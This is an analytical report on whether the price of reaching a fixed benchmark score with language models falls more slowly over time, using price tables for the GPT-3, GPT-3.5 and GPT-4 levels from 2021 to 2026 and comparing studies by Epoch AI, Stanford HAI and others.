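# Does the price of a fixed level of AI capability fall more slowly as the level ages?

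## What does it mean for the price of a capability level to fall, and for the fall to slow?

Companies that run large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, charge by the amount of text the models process. Since 2021 the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen very quickly. The most widely quoted figure comes from the *AI Index 2025*, an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The price of using a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on a standard test fell more than 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens (units of text) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024.

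The first and last prices, with their dates, give the size and average rate of a fall but don't show whether it slowed. A price could end up 280 times lower by dropping by the same proportion every month, or by collapsing at the start and then barely moving. In this case the first tenfold drop took little more than three months, according to a table of prices by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The average rate also depends on the length of the period. Stanford HAI gave it as approximately 18 months, which would make the level 43 times cheaper each year. Epoch AI's dates for the same two prices are 22 months apart, which lowers the annual figure to about 21.

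### Tokens, benchmarks and models

A language model handles text as tokens, which in English average about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Sellers charge one price for input tokens, which the user supplies, and a usually higher price for output tokens, which the model generates. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, using tokens that the user never sees. OpenAI bills these as output.

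To compare models by a single number, analysts blend the input and output prices, usually counting input three times and output once. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed GPT-3.5 Turbo at $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens, a blended token price of (3 × 0.50 + 1.50) / 4 = $0.75. The weights matter when input and output prices fall by different factors. The much newer GPT-5 nano, at $0.05 and $0.40, is ten times cheaper than GPT-3.5 Turbo for input, under four times cheaper for output and 5.5 times cheaper on the blended price. *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), an analysis for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, uses a plain average of the two prices, which would put the difference at 4.4 times.

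The cost of a task depends on the number of tokens used as well as the price per token. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), an essay on inference (running a trained model), gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. To score about 27%, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. OpenAI charges $4.40 per million output tokens for o4-mini and $14 for GPT-5.2, so the cost of the output fell by nearly two-thirds, from about $190 to about $70, even though the price per token tripled.

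FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions on which researchers score many models. Two others that recur in the price literature are MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects, and GPQA Diamond, which has doctoral-level science questions. A *capability level* is a fixed score on a named benchmark, usually the score a well-known model had at release. The GPT-3.5 level, for example, is 64.8% on MMLU. This definition is narrow, since two models with the same score on one benchmark can differ widely on other tasks.

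A model's parameters are the numbers that its training adjusts, and a model with fewer of them generally needs less computation for each token. One way to make a cheap model is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model learns to imitate answers it could not easily have learned to produce alone. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download. If the licence allows, any company with suitable chips can host it and compete on price. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes between unrestricted, restricted and noncommercial releases. Only researchers may use the noncommercial ones, so those releases do not push prices down.

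### The price of a level

The *price of a level* is the lowest price of any model on sale that matches or exceeds the score. GPT-4 easily passed the GPT-3.5 level when it came out in March 2023, but it didn't change the level's price, because it cost a blended $37.50 per million tokens and GPT-3.5 Turbo already cost $2. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, the model behind the $0.07 figure, scores 75% on MMLU, ten points more than the level requires. The *age* of a level is the time since a model on sale first reached it.

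A price defined in this way moves in steps. It stays the same until someone releases a cheaper model that is good enough, or cuts the price of an existing one, and then it drops at once. It can also rise if the cheapest seller withdraws. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), a study of benchmark costs from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports such increases when low-cost hosts stopped supporting old models. The study excludes these increases from its data as unrepresentative of technical progress, which is reasonable for its purpose, though a buyer who needed one of those models did pay more.

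Unlike the price of a capability level, the price of a single proprietary model usually stays the same. Gundlach and colleagues found only one instance of a proprietary developer changing the token price of an existing model. OpenAI still charges $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, although by February 2025 Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash beat the original GPT-4's MMLU score at a blended price of $0.18 per million. GPT-3.5 Turbo costs the same today as in *Language models*, an older OpenAI price list. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-3.5 Turbo* has directed customers since July 2024 to GPT-4o mini, which is cheaper and more capable. Capability levels become cheaper mainly because new models undercut old ones.

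The price of a level also does not track the price of the best model. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, a blended $20, which is what GPT-3.5 cost in November 2022. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's top model at $8 and $40, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version. Measured per task, however, the best performance has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the cost of running the top-scoring model of the day on three benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because better results took larger models and longer reasoning. News coverage has sometimes confused the price of a level with the price of the best model. Jones (2025), in *Scientific American*, correctly described the drop from $20 to 7 cents as the cost of scoring just over 60% on MMLU, but Tom's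 Hardware's *AI costs drop 280-fold, but harmful incidents rise 56% in last year* presented the same numbers as the cost of prompting "high-end" models, even though a model at the GPT-3.5 level was nowhere near the high end by October 2024.

### Price and cost

The price also depends on the seller's markup, the multiple it charges over what it spends on chips, electricity and staff. If those costs fall threefold in a year and competition halves the markup, the price falls sixfold. Engineers may go on finding savings for many years, but a seller that charges four times its cost can cut its price only fourfold by reducing its markup before it sells at a loss.

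Sellers rarely publish their costs, so researchers have to infer them. Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models, reasoning that a host cannot charge much more than its chips cost when any rival can offer the identical model. Prices of closed models fell faster, and the researchers treated the difference as a rough measure of competition. The method is imperfect because hosts can also sell below cost to win customers. The researchers dropped prices of zero, which they took for promotions, but smaller discounts would remain in the data. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* attributed falling prices to both a more competitive market and large gains in efficiency, but prices alone don't show how much each contributed.

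### Measuring the rate

The *annual reduction factor*, *f*, is the number of times cheaper a level becomes in a year. If the price goes from P₀ to P₁ over *t* years, then

f = (P₀ / P₁)^(1/t).

An equivalent measure is the halving time, the number of months in which the price falls by half at that rate:

halving time = 12 × ln 2 / ln f.

A price that falls 10x a year, or 90%, halves every 3.6 months (12 × 0.693 / 2.303). Hardware price-performance, the computing performance that a dollar of AI chips buys, has grown 1.49x a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026. Getting 49% more for a dollar makes a given amount of computation 33% cheaper. If chips were the only thing improving, and sellers passed on the whole gain, prices would halve about every 21 months (12 × 0.693 / 0.399). Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%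 for the annual growth, which corresponds to halving times of roughly 27 to 16 months.

On a chart with a logarithmic price axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so a drop from $20 to $2 takes up as much height as a drop from $0.20 to $0.02. A constant *f* appears as a straight line, and a slowdown appears as a line that flattens. Appenzeller drew 10x a year as a straight dashed line on such a chart and judged it a fairly good fit for two MMLU levels. Gundlach and colleagues also fitted the logarithm of price to a single time trend. Such a fit gives one average rate for the whole period, so a researcher looking for a slowdown has to compare an early stretch of a level's history with a later one.

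Dollar amounts are a poor guide to whether the fall is slowing. The table follows two hypothetical levels that both start at $20 per million tokens. The first becomes 10x cheaper every year, while the second becomes 10x cheaper each year for two years and then falls at the hardware rate.

| Age of level | Constant 10x: price | Drop over the year | 10x, then 1.49x: price | Drop over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
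| 0 years | $20 | – | $20 | – |
| 1 year | $2 | $18 | $2 | $18 |
| 2 years | $0.20 | $1.80 | $0.20 | $1.80 |
| 3 years | $0.02 | $0.18 | $0.134 | $0.066 |
| 4 years | $0.002 | $0.018 | $0.090 | $0.044 |

The yearly drop in the first level's price shrinks from $18 to less than two cents, but the price falls by the same percentage each year. The second level's decline has slowed, yet in the fourth year its price falls by more cents than the first level's. Only the ratio of one year's price to the next shows which decline has slowed.

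### The two-part hypothesis

The hypothesis is that the price of a capability level falls fast in the first years after the level appears, then more slowly. The price falls fast at first because developers learn to reach the same score with smaller and smaller models, while competition between sellers reduces the markup. Once the model is about as small as it can be and the markup is thin, the remaining savings come from cheaper computation, so the price falls roughly as fast as hardware gets cheaper, about 1.49x a year.

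Epoch AI's 2026 essay on inference costs is the closest published statement of this view. It gives a very rough estimate that a given capability becomes 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, but warns that the decline might slow because models below a certain size probably can't gain strong general ability to act on their own, however much they are distilled. Appenzeller had already raised the possibility of a slowdown in 2024. Some of the causes he lists for falling prices, such as storing a model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 16, plainly cannot repeat for long. Neither source estimates the slower rate. The idea that hardware sets this rate is a further inference and may be too pessimistic, since better software for running an unchanged model could keep prices falling faster than chips alone would allow.

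If the prices of young levels fell no faster than those of old levels over the same months, that would be evidence against the fast phase. One proposed cause could also be wrong while others are right. For example, if the *same-model price*, the price of one unchanged model over time, fell as quickly as the price of the capability level it meets, smaller models would have contributed nothing to the fall, and competition, software or chips would have to explain it.

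If a level four or five years old were still becoming several times cheaper every year, that would be evidence against a slow phase, particularly if ever smaller models were the reason. A price that stopped falling altogether while chips kept improving would also be evidence against it, because hardware would then not be setting the pace. This could happen for reasons unrelated to technology, if few sellers care about the level. Appenzeller observed in 2024 that the main providers seemed willing to concede the cheap end of the market and concentrate on their best models.

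Either test needs a long price record. If a level's price is falling 10x a year, it should fall about threefold in six months, but prices move in steps, so six months without a change may mean only that the next small model is late. At the hardware rate, a single halving takes 21 months, and the hardware trend is uneven. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as spending shifted to a new generation of Nvidia chips. The comparison also has to follow one level over time. If the price of an easy level falls slowly in the same year that the price of a hard one falls fast, the cause may be age, but it may equally be something about easy levels that was true from the start.

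## How have prices moved for the oldest levels, those of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4?

The longest price records cover three levels that OpenAI's models set between 2021 and 2023: GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU, GPT-3.5's 64.8% and the original GPT-4's 86.0%. The price of the GPT-3.5 level fell fastest in its first year, while the prices of the other two fell slowly at first and then faster. The price of both the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 levels has since fallen much more slowly, from $0.07 per million tokens in October 2024 to about $0.025 in November 2026, or 1.6x a year. There is no reliable MMLU-based price for the GPT-4 level after February 2025.

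The prices up to February 2025 come from Epoch AI, which kept each model that was cheaper than every earlier model with the required score. It used the developer's own price where the developer sold the model, and otherwise the median price among the companies hosting it. All prices are blended three to one. In the table, Llama models are open-weight models from Meta, Gemini models are from Google, and Claude 3 Haiku is from Anthropic. An empty cell means the level's price did not change.

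| Date | Model behind the step | GPT-3 level | GPT-3.5 level | GPT-4 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Nov 2021 | GPT-3 | $60 | | |
| 1 Sep 2022 | GPT-3, price cut | $20 | | |
| 30 Nov 2022 | GPT-3.5 | | $20 | |
| 6 Mar 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | $2 | $2 | |
| 14 Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | | | $37.50 |
| 18 Jul 2023 | Llama 2 13B | $0.56 | | |
| 6 Nov 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, new version | | $0.75 | |
| 6 Nov 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | | | $15 |
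| 1 Dec 2023 | Llama 2 7B | $0.20 | | |
| 4 Mar 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | | $0.50 | |
| 14 Apr 2024 | Llama 2 7B, price cut | $0.13 | | |
| 10 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | | $0.13 | |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | | | $7.50 |
| 23 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | | | $2.19 |
| 23 Jul 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | $0.10 | $0.10 | |
| 24 Sep 2024 | Llama 3.2 3B | $0.08 | | |
| 3 Oct 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | $0.07 | $0.07 | |
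| 5 Feb 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | | | $0.18 |

Some of the dates may be too early. Epoch AI lists the May and September 2024 versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash at the same price, $0.13, and both versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro at $2.19, so the price drops dated to May could reflect cuts made later that year. Moving them by a few months would not change any of the yearly figures below.

### The fall in each year of age

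Dividing the price at the start of each year of a level's age by the price at the end gives the following factors.

| Year of age | GPT-3 level | GPT-3.5 level | GPT-4 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 / 20 = 3x | 20 / 0.75 = 27x | 37.50 / 15 = 2.5x |
| Second | 20 / 0.56 = 36x | 0.75 / 0.07 = 11x | 15 / 0.18 = 83x |
| Third | 0.56 / 0.07 = 8x | | |

Appenzeller points out that when GPT-3 went on general sale, no other model could reach its level. The only price change in the first year was OpenAI's own cut from $60 to $20. In the second year, the price fell tenfold with GPT-3.5 Turbo and another 3.6x with Llama 2 13B. The third year had more drops than either of the first two, but each was smaller than the one before: 2.8x, 1.5x, 1.3x, 1.25x and 1.1x. From December 2023 to October 2024, the price fell at a rate of only about 3.5x a year.

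The figures for the second and third years are sensitive to the date of one price. Llama 2 7B appears at $0.20 on 1 December 2023, eleven days after the level's second anniversary. Meta had released the model that July, so some host may well have sold it at a similar price earlier. Counting it in the second year would change the yearly price falls from 3x, 36x and 8x to 3x, 100x and 2.9x. The price would still have fallen slowly, then fast, then more slowly, but the slowdown in the third year would be even sharper.

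A single average rate hides this. In Appenzeller's separate record, which uses a threshold of 42% and a plain average of input and output prices, the price fell from $60 to $0.06 in three years, an average of 10x a year. Epoch AI fitted a constant rate of about 12x a year to its own prices for the level, near the low end of the 9x to 900x that it found across all levels. The fitted price was too low in September 2022, at $8.78 when the real price was $20. It was too high in December 2023, at $0.40, twice the real price, and too low again in October 2024, at $0.05 when the real price was $0.07. These errors are what we would expect if the decline was slow at both ends and fast in the middle.

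The GPT-3.5 level fits the two-part hypothesis best, but its fast start depends on one product, GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI put GPT-3.5 on sale at $20 and released GPT-3.5 Turbo at $2 96 days later. Over the rest of the first year, the price fell another 2.7x. Measured from the release of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the price fell from $2 to $0.07 in 19 months, a 29x drop, or about 8x a year. Including the first 96 days raises the rate to 21x a year.

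Epoch AI also tracked the level that GPT-3.5 Turbo set, 68% on MMLU, and the same models lowered its price. Because that level first went on sale at $2, after the tenfold drop, its price fell 4x in the first year (from $2 to Claude 3 Haiku's $0.50) and 7x in the second (from $0.50 to $0.07). Raising the threshold by about three points is enough to reverse which year had the faster fall.

### The GPT-4 level and the choice of test

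The GPT-4 level had the slowest start of any level. For almost eight months no model matched GPT-4's MMLU score at a lower price, until OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo. In the second year GPT-4o halved the price, and ten days later Gemini 1.5 Pro brought it to $2.19. The last drop, twelvefold to $0.18, came with Gemini 2.0 Flash less than six weeks before the level's second anniversary. If Google had released that model in April 2025, the price would have fallen 6.8x in the second year instead of 83x. The drop may also have been less sudden than it looks. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, appears in Epoch AI's data at $0.48 from December 2024, but it has no MMLU score there and so could not be counted.

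Here too, a small change in the threshold makes a large difference to the measured price decline. Appenzeller found that the price of scoring 83% on MMLU fell about 62-fold between March 2023 and November 2024. Over the same months, the price of scoring 86% fell 17-fold, from $37.50 to $2.19. Part of the gap arises because the two figures blend prices differently and because Appenzeller left out Google. The age of the levels doesn't explain the gap, since GPT-4 was the first model to reach both scores.

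MMLU is also only one measure of what GPT-4 could do. Epoch AI tracked the price of matching the original GPT-4's score on three other tests: GPQA Diamond, HumanEval (short programming problems) and Chatbot Arena, which rates chatbots by having people compare their answers in pairs.

| GPT-4's score on | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (86%) | 37.50 / 15 = 2.5x | 15 / 0.18 = 83x |
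| Chatbot Arena (1,186 points) | 37.50 / 6 = 6.3x | 6 / 0.07 = 86x |
| GPQA Diamond (33%) | 37.50 / 0.50 = 75x | 0.50 / 0.12 = 4.2x |
| HumanEval (67%) | 37.50 / 0.50 = 75x | 0.50 / 0.10 = 5x |

The price of GPT-4's level fell slowly at first and then quickly on MMLU and Chatbot Arena, but quickly at first and then slowly on GPQA Diamond and HumanEval. The HumanEval result is fairly robust. In June 2023, three months after GPT-4's release, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo priced at $3.25 scored 71%, four points more than GPT-4. By November, a version with the same score cost $0.75.

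The GPQA Diamond result is much weaker. It depends on Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic released ten days before the level's first anniversary and which scored exactly the required 33%. If Anthropic had released it two weeks later, the measured fall would be 6x in the first year and 50x in the second. A score of 33% is also weak evidence that a model could replace GPT-4. The questions have four possible answers, so guessing gets about 25%, and Epoch AI puts the standard error of its own scores on the test at around three points. For example, Mistral NeMo, a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI, reaches 33% on GPQA Diamond but falls short of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 68% on MMLU.

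### How the price curves merge

The GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 levels have rarely differed much in price. GPT-3.5 launched at $20, the same price as GPT-3, and GPT-3.5 Turbo then lowered the price of both levels to $2. The prices separated in July 2023, when Llama 2 13B became a cheaper option for buyers who needed only GPT-3's score. The gap was widest in April 2024, when the GPT-3.5 level cost $0.50 and the GPT-3 level $0.13, a ratio of 3.8. Gemini 1.5 Flash closed the gap the following month by offering the GPT-3.5 level for $0.13. In October, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, which scores 75% on MMLU, became the cheapest model at both levels.

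If a company can sell a model that scores 75% for $0.07, customers will buy one that scores 45% only if it costs less. But once models are small, a host saves less by running a weaker one. So below some score, the price of a level is the price of the weakest model worth selling, and it changes only when that model's price does.

Prices from 2026 support this. LM Market Cap's *Cost Trends*, which collects prices every week, listed Llama 3.2 1B in late October at $0.03 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens, a blended $0.07. The larger and much more capable Llama 3.1 8B cost less there, at a blended $0.06. Future AGI's *DeepInfra models & pricing*, a directory of one host's prices, lists Llama 3.2 3B at $0.020 per million tokens and Llama 3.1 8B at $0.025, so choosing the weaker model saves only half a cent per million tokens.

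Since October 2024 one model has generally set the price of both levels, so any slowdown in one appears in the other, and the two do not provide separate evidence about old levels. The merged price can also hide technical progress. Appenzeller wrote in 2024 that a model with one billion parameters already outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. If developers have since found ways to reach 43.9% with a much smaller model, that progress will appear in price lists only if a company finds the model worth selling. People can also run such a model on their own phones or laptops, at a cost that token prices do not include.

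The price of the GPT-4 level has moved closer to those of the other two. The GPT-4 level cost 19 times as much as the GPT-3.5 level in March 2023 and 31 times as much in October 2024. By February 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash had brought the ratio down to 2.6, with the GPT-4 level at $0.18 per million tokens and the GPT-3.5 level at $0.07, a difference of 11 cents.

### The GPT-3.5 level in 2026

A price after February 2025 can extend the record only if it belongs to a model with a known MMLU score of at least 64.8%. The safest candidate is Llama 3.1 8B, which scores 71% in Epoch AI's data. DeepInfra, a company that hosts open-weight models, charged $0.02 for input and $0.04 for output in late November 2026, which gives a blended price of (3 × 0.02 + 0.04) / 4 = $0.025. These prices are for a version with "Turbo" in its name. Hosts often speed up such versions by storing the model's numbers less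 precisely, which can reduce accuracy, but the model could lose six points and still qualify. Another host, Novita AI (2026), also charged $0.02 for input, so DeepInfra's price was not just one host's promotion.

From $0.07 on 3 October 2024 to $0.025 on 24 November 2026 is a fall of 2.8x in 2.14 years. The annual reduction factor is

f = (0.07 / 0.025)^(1/2.14) = 1.6,

which corresponds to a halving time of about 17 months. The comparison probably flatters the recent rate. Epoch AI took the median host's price for Llama models, whereas $0.025 is close to the lowest any host charged. Some host may already have been selling below $0.07 in October 2024, since Appenzeller found Llama 3.2 3B at $0.06 the following month when Epoch AI had it at $0.08. Comparing the cheapest host then with the cheapest host now might show a fall of less than 2.8x.

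Other small models did not have a lasting lower price. Mistral NeMo also passes the GPT-3.5 level in Epoch AI's data, but in November DeepInfra charged $0.029 for its input and $0.03 for its output, a blended $0.029. Novita AI charged $0.03 for input to Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, a version of which scored 72.25% in tests run by Liquid AI. Google's Gemma 3 4B scored only 58.35% in the same tests, and it costs more than Llama 3.1 8B at DeepInfra.

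The lowest price on record for the level is half of DeepInfra's, and it is for LFM2-8B-A1B, a model that Liquid AI designed for phones and laptops. The model has 8.3 billion parameters but uses only about 1.5 billion of them for each token, which reduces the computation. In December 2025, OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosts, listed it at $0.05 and $0.10, or a blended $0.0625 (*LiquidAI/LFM2-8B-A1B*, 2025). By March 2026, OpenRouter's *LiquidAI* page listed it at $0.01 and $0.02, or a blended $0.0125.

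LFM2-8B-A1B may not reach GPT-3.5's level. Liquid AI reports in *LFM2-8B-A1B*, its own description of the model, that it scores 64.84% on MMLU. That is 0.04 points above GPT-3.5, or about six of the test's 14,000 questions. Liquid AI's smaller LFM2-2.6B falls just short of GPT-3.5, with 64.42%. However, Liquid AI also measured Llama 3.2 3B at 60.35%, while Epoch AI lists that model at 64%. If Liquid AI's testing is generally stricter by a few points, LFM2-8B-A1B passes comfortably by Epoch AI's standard. It is more doubtful that the model could replace GPT-3.5 in practice, because Liquid AI advises against using its small models for programming or for tasks that require much knowledge.

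The offer did not last either. LM Market Cap listed LFM2-8B-A1B as the cheapest paid model from mid-February until the end of March, when Mistral NeMo replaced it, even though Mistral NeMo had cost about twice as much in February. From mid-May to late August, the cheapest was inclusionAI's Ling-2.6-flash. In June, VePrompts' *LLM Pricing Trends* also put it at the top of its list, at $0.01 and $0.03, a blended $0.015. It has no known MMLU score, but Design for Online's *inclusionAI* page places its benchmark results well above those of most small and mid-tier models, so it probably passes the GPT-3.5 level too. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Ling 2.6 Flash API 제공업체 벤치마킹 및 분석*, which compares companies selling access to the model, no longer listed any.

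| Date | Model | Source | Input / output | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2025 | LFM2-8B-A1B | OpenRouter | $0.05 / $0.10 | $0.0625 |
| Feb 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | LM Market Cap | $0.02 / $0.05 | $0.0275 |
| Mar 2026 | LFM2-8B-A1B | OpenRouter | $0.01 / $0.02 | $0.0125 |
| Jun 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | VePrompts | $0.02 / $0.03 | $0.0225 |
| Jun 2026 | Ling-2.6-flash (no MMLU score) | VePrompts | $0.01 / $0.03 | $0.015 |
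| Oct 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | LM Market Cap | $0.05 / $0.08 | $0.0575 |
| Nov 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepInfra | $0.02 / $0.04 | $0.025 |
| Nov 2026 | Mistral NeMo | DeepInfra | $0.029 / $0.03 | $0.029 |

How fast the price has fallen since October 2024 depends on how lapsed offers are treated. If only offers still available in November 2026 count, the price fell 1.6x a year. Under Epoch AI's method, a level's price never rises, so the $0.0125 of March 2026 would still apply in November if LFM2-8B-A1B qualifies, and the rate would be 2.2x. Measuring only to March gives 3.3x, but that exaggerates the rate because the end date is chosen for having the lowest price. Even 3.3x is far below the 11x of the level's second year, so the decline slowed whichever offers count.

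For a buyer, the price of the GPT-3.5 level rose from $0.0125 in March 2026 to $0.025 in November. LM Market Cap's prices for individual models also rose. Between February and late October, Llama 3.1 8B went from a blended $0.0275 to $0.0575, and Mistral NeMo from $0.025 to $0.029. Of the 53 models with the largest price changes over those months, LM Market Cap lists 42 as having become more expensive. Its October price for Llama 3.1 8B is more than twice DeepInfra's November price, probably because the two reflect different hosts.

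At prices this low, a difference of half a cent noticeably changes the estimated rate of decline. If the November price were $0.03 instead of $0.025, the rate since October 2024 would be 1.5x a year, and at $0.02 it would be 1.8x. The central figure of 1.6x is within Epoch AI's range of 1.36x to 1.66x a year for hardware price-performance, as the two-part hypothesis predicts. But with a margin of half a cent either way, the match could easily be a coincidence.

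The November price is for Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in July 2024, when the median host charged $0.10 for it. The lasting part of the fall therefore came from hosts charging less for an old model. LFM2-8B-A1B, which needs less computation per token, was cheaper for only a few weeks.

It isn't clear how evenly the fall was spread over the two years. In 2025, *LLM pricing calculator (updated)*, by the programmer Simon Willison, still listed Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B at $0.04 and $0.15, almost the same as at its release. Only Amazon's Nova Micro, at a blended $0.061, and the very small Ministral 3B, at $0.04, were cheaper. By February 2026 Llama 3.1 8B cost $0.0275, and DeepInfra charged about the same nine months later, in November. These figures suggest that most of the lasting drop happened in 2025.

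### The GPT-4 level after February 2025

The last recorded price for the GPT-4 level on MMLU is $0.18, from when the level was not quite two years old. Cheaper models that could do most of what GPT-4 did very probably exist, but their developers and the firms that test them increasingly report scores on harder tests. Design for Online's *LiquidAI* page, for instance, lists LFM2-8B-A1B's results on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, but not on MMLU itself. The best of the small models in Liquid AI's comparison, Qwen3 4B, falls almost 14 points short of 86%. Without a later price for the same score, nobody can tell whether the price of the GPT-4 level fell more slowly in its third year, as the price of the GPT-3.5 level did.

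GPQA Diamond allows a longer record, though with a weak threshold of 33%. Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, met that threshold at a price of $0.12 in December 2024. Mistral NeMo, which also meets it, cost $0.029 in November 2026, so the price had fallen about fourfold in two years, or 2.1x a year. Ling-2.6-flash probably qualifies too. It cost $0.015 in June 2026, which would mean a fall of about 4x a year up to then, but it was no longer available to buyers by late August. LFM2-8B-A1B was even cheaper in March. Design for Online gives it 34.4%, which just passes, but Liquid AI's own GPQA result was 29.3%, which would not.

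By this measure, the GPT-4 level became 75 times cheaper in its first year and about 4 times cheaper in its second, and its price has since fallen by roughly half each year. This fits the steady slowdown that the hypothesis predicts. However, on this test a difference of ten days determines whether the first year's decline looks fast or slow, and a model that scores below GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU counts as equal to GPT-4.

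## What do studies covering many capability levels find?

Most studies that compare many levels find that prices have fallen faster for newer and harder levels than for older and easier ones. The reported rates of decline range from 1.7x to 900x a year, partly because the studies cover different periods and partly because some track the price of a token and others the cost of a task. No study follows a level for more than three years, and most fit a single rate to each level or group of levels, which would hide a slowdown.

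### Newer levels have fallen faster

Epoch AI published the widest comparison in March 2025. It covers 21 levels on six benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, HumanEval, Chatbot Arena, MATH-500 and MATH level 5. Each level is the score of a model that beat every earlier model on that benchmark. Epoch AI fitted a constant rate of decline to each level's record-low prices and found that prices fell by between 9x and 900x a year, with a median of 50x.

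The rate for each level is calculated from the fitted prices in Epoch AI's data. The table groups the levels by the model that set them, and the length of the record is the time from the first price to the last price drop.

| Model that set the level | Levels | Length of record | Fitted fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6 | 16–34 months | 9x–18x |
| GPT-4 | 5 | 16–23 months | 16x–76x |
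| GPT-4 Turbo | 5 | 11–15 months | 36x–250x |
| GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 7–9 months | 180x–870x |

The highest rates of decline come from the shortest price records. Matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond cost $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 and $0.12 that December, a 63-fold drop in seven months. Epoch AI rounds the annual rate to 900x, but no level in the data became 900 times cheaper. Another year at that rate would have brought the price to about $0.00013 by December 2025, roughly a hundredth of what the cheapest paid model of any quality cost in March 2026. So at least for this level, the price must have started to fall much more slowly before the level was two years old.

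The 21 levels are also far from independent, since they share only 36 separate prices. One small model, Phi 4, set the final price for nine of the levels. Epoch AI warns that developers may train models on benchmark questions, or design training with benchmarks in mind, and that this seems to have become more common since 2024. If so, some of the fastest price falls reflect small models that do better on tests than in actual use.

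In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) sorted the models on OpenRouter into bands by their score on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis calculates from eight benchmarks. They plotted the lowest input price in each band from July 2023 to December 2025. The price of a GPT-4-class model fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years, or about 32x a year. They describe the drops for models in the class of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, as "if anything, more rapid", but don't give a rate.

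In one case, the price of o1-class capability fell by a factor of 27 in two quarters. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1 and for the preview version released in the third quarter of 2024. In the first quarter of 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek offered its reasoning model, R1, at $0.55.

A 1,000-fold fall in price is about five times as large as the fall for GPT-4's MMLU level over a similar period. Part of the difference is probably due to the index, which includes competition mathematics and programming, where recent small models are much better than GPT-4 was. The input price also leaves out reasoning tokens, which matters most for the o1 class. The price history is incomplete before November 2024, so the chart can't show exactly when the price of the GPT-4 class fell.

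Most buyers do not pay the lowest price. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost 87% less than closed models with the same index score and other features, but accounted for only a quarter of the tokens on OpenRouter in December 2025. The average price customers paid stayed near $1 per million input tokens throughout 2025, as they moved to better models instead of paying less.

### Which of the older levels slowed down

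When Epoch AI excluded prices from before January 2024, the median rate of price decline rose from 50x to 200x a year. The rates increased even for levels that models had reached before 2024, though they should have decreased if the price of a level falls more slowly as the level ages. Epoch AI concluded that prices had recently begun to fall faster at all levels.

The method exaggerates this acceleration because it fits a line only to the dates when the price reached a record low, ignoring any time before the first of these dates and after the last. GPT-3.5's MMLU level had four record lows in 2024, between March and October, and a line fitted to them falls at about 23x a year. But the level already cost $0.75 on 1 January 2024, and it still cost $0.07 in February 2025, when the data end. Over those 13 months the price fell at 8.7x a year, compared with 20x a year before 2024.

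The same calculation is possible for all eleven levels that models had set by mid-2023. It uses the price on 1 January 2024 to compare the annual rate of price decline before that date with the rate from then until 5 February 2025.

| Price on 1 January 2024 | Levels | Annual fall before | Annual fall after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 4 | 3x–5x | 56x–133x |
| $0.75 or less | 7 | 3x–131x | 2.6x–8.7x |

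The prices of all four levels that still cost $15 at the start of 2024 fell much faster after that than before. Of the seven levels that already cost $0.75 or less, five had slower price declines than before. For the other two, GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on MMLU and Chatbot Arena, the rate of decline rose from 3.3x to 8.7x a year.

In 2024, prices fell steeply for the expensive levels, while the decline slowed for most of the cheap ones. Nine of the eleven levels appeared between March and June 2023, so the two groups differ much less in age than in how far their prices had already fallen.

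### The cost of a whole benchmark run

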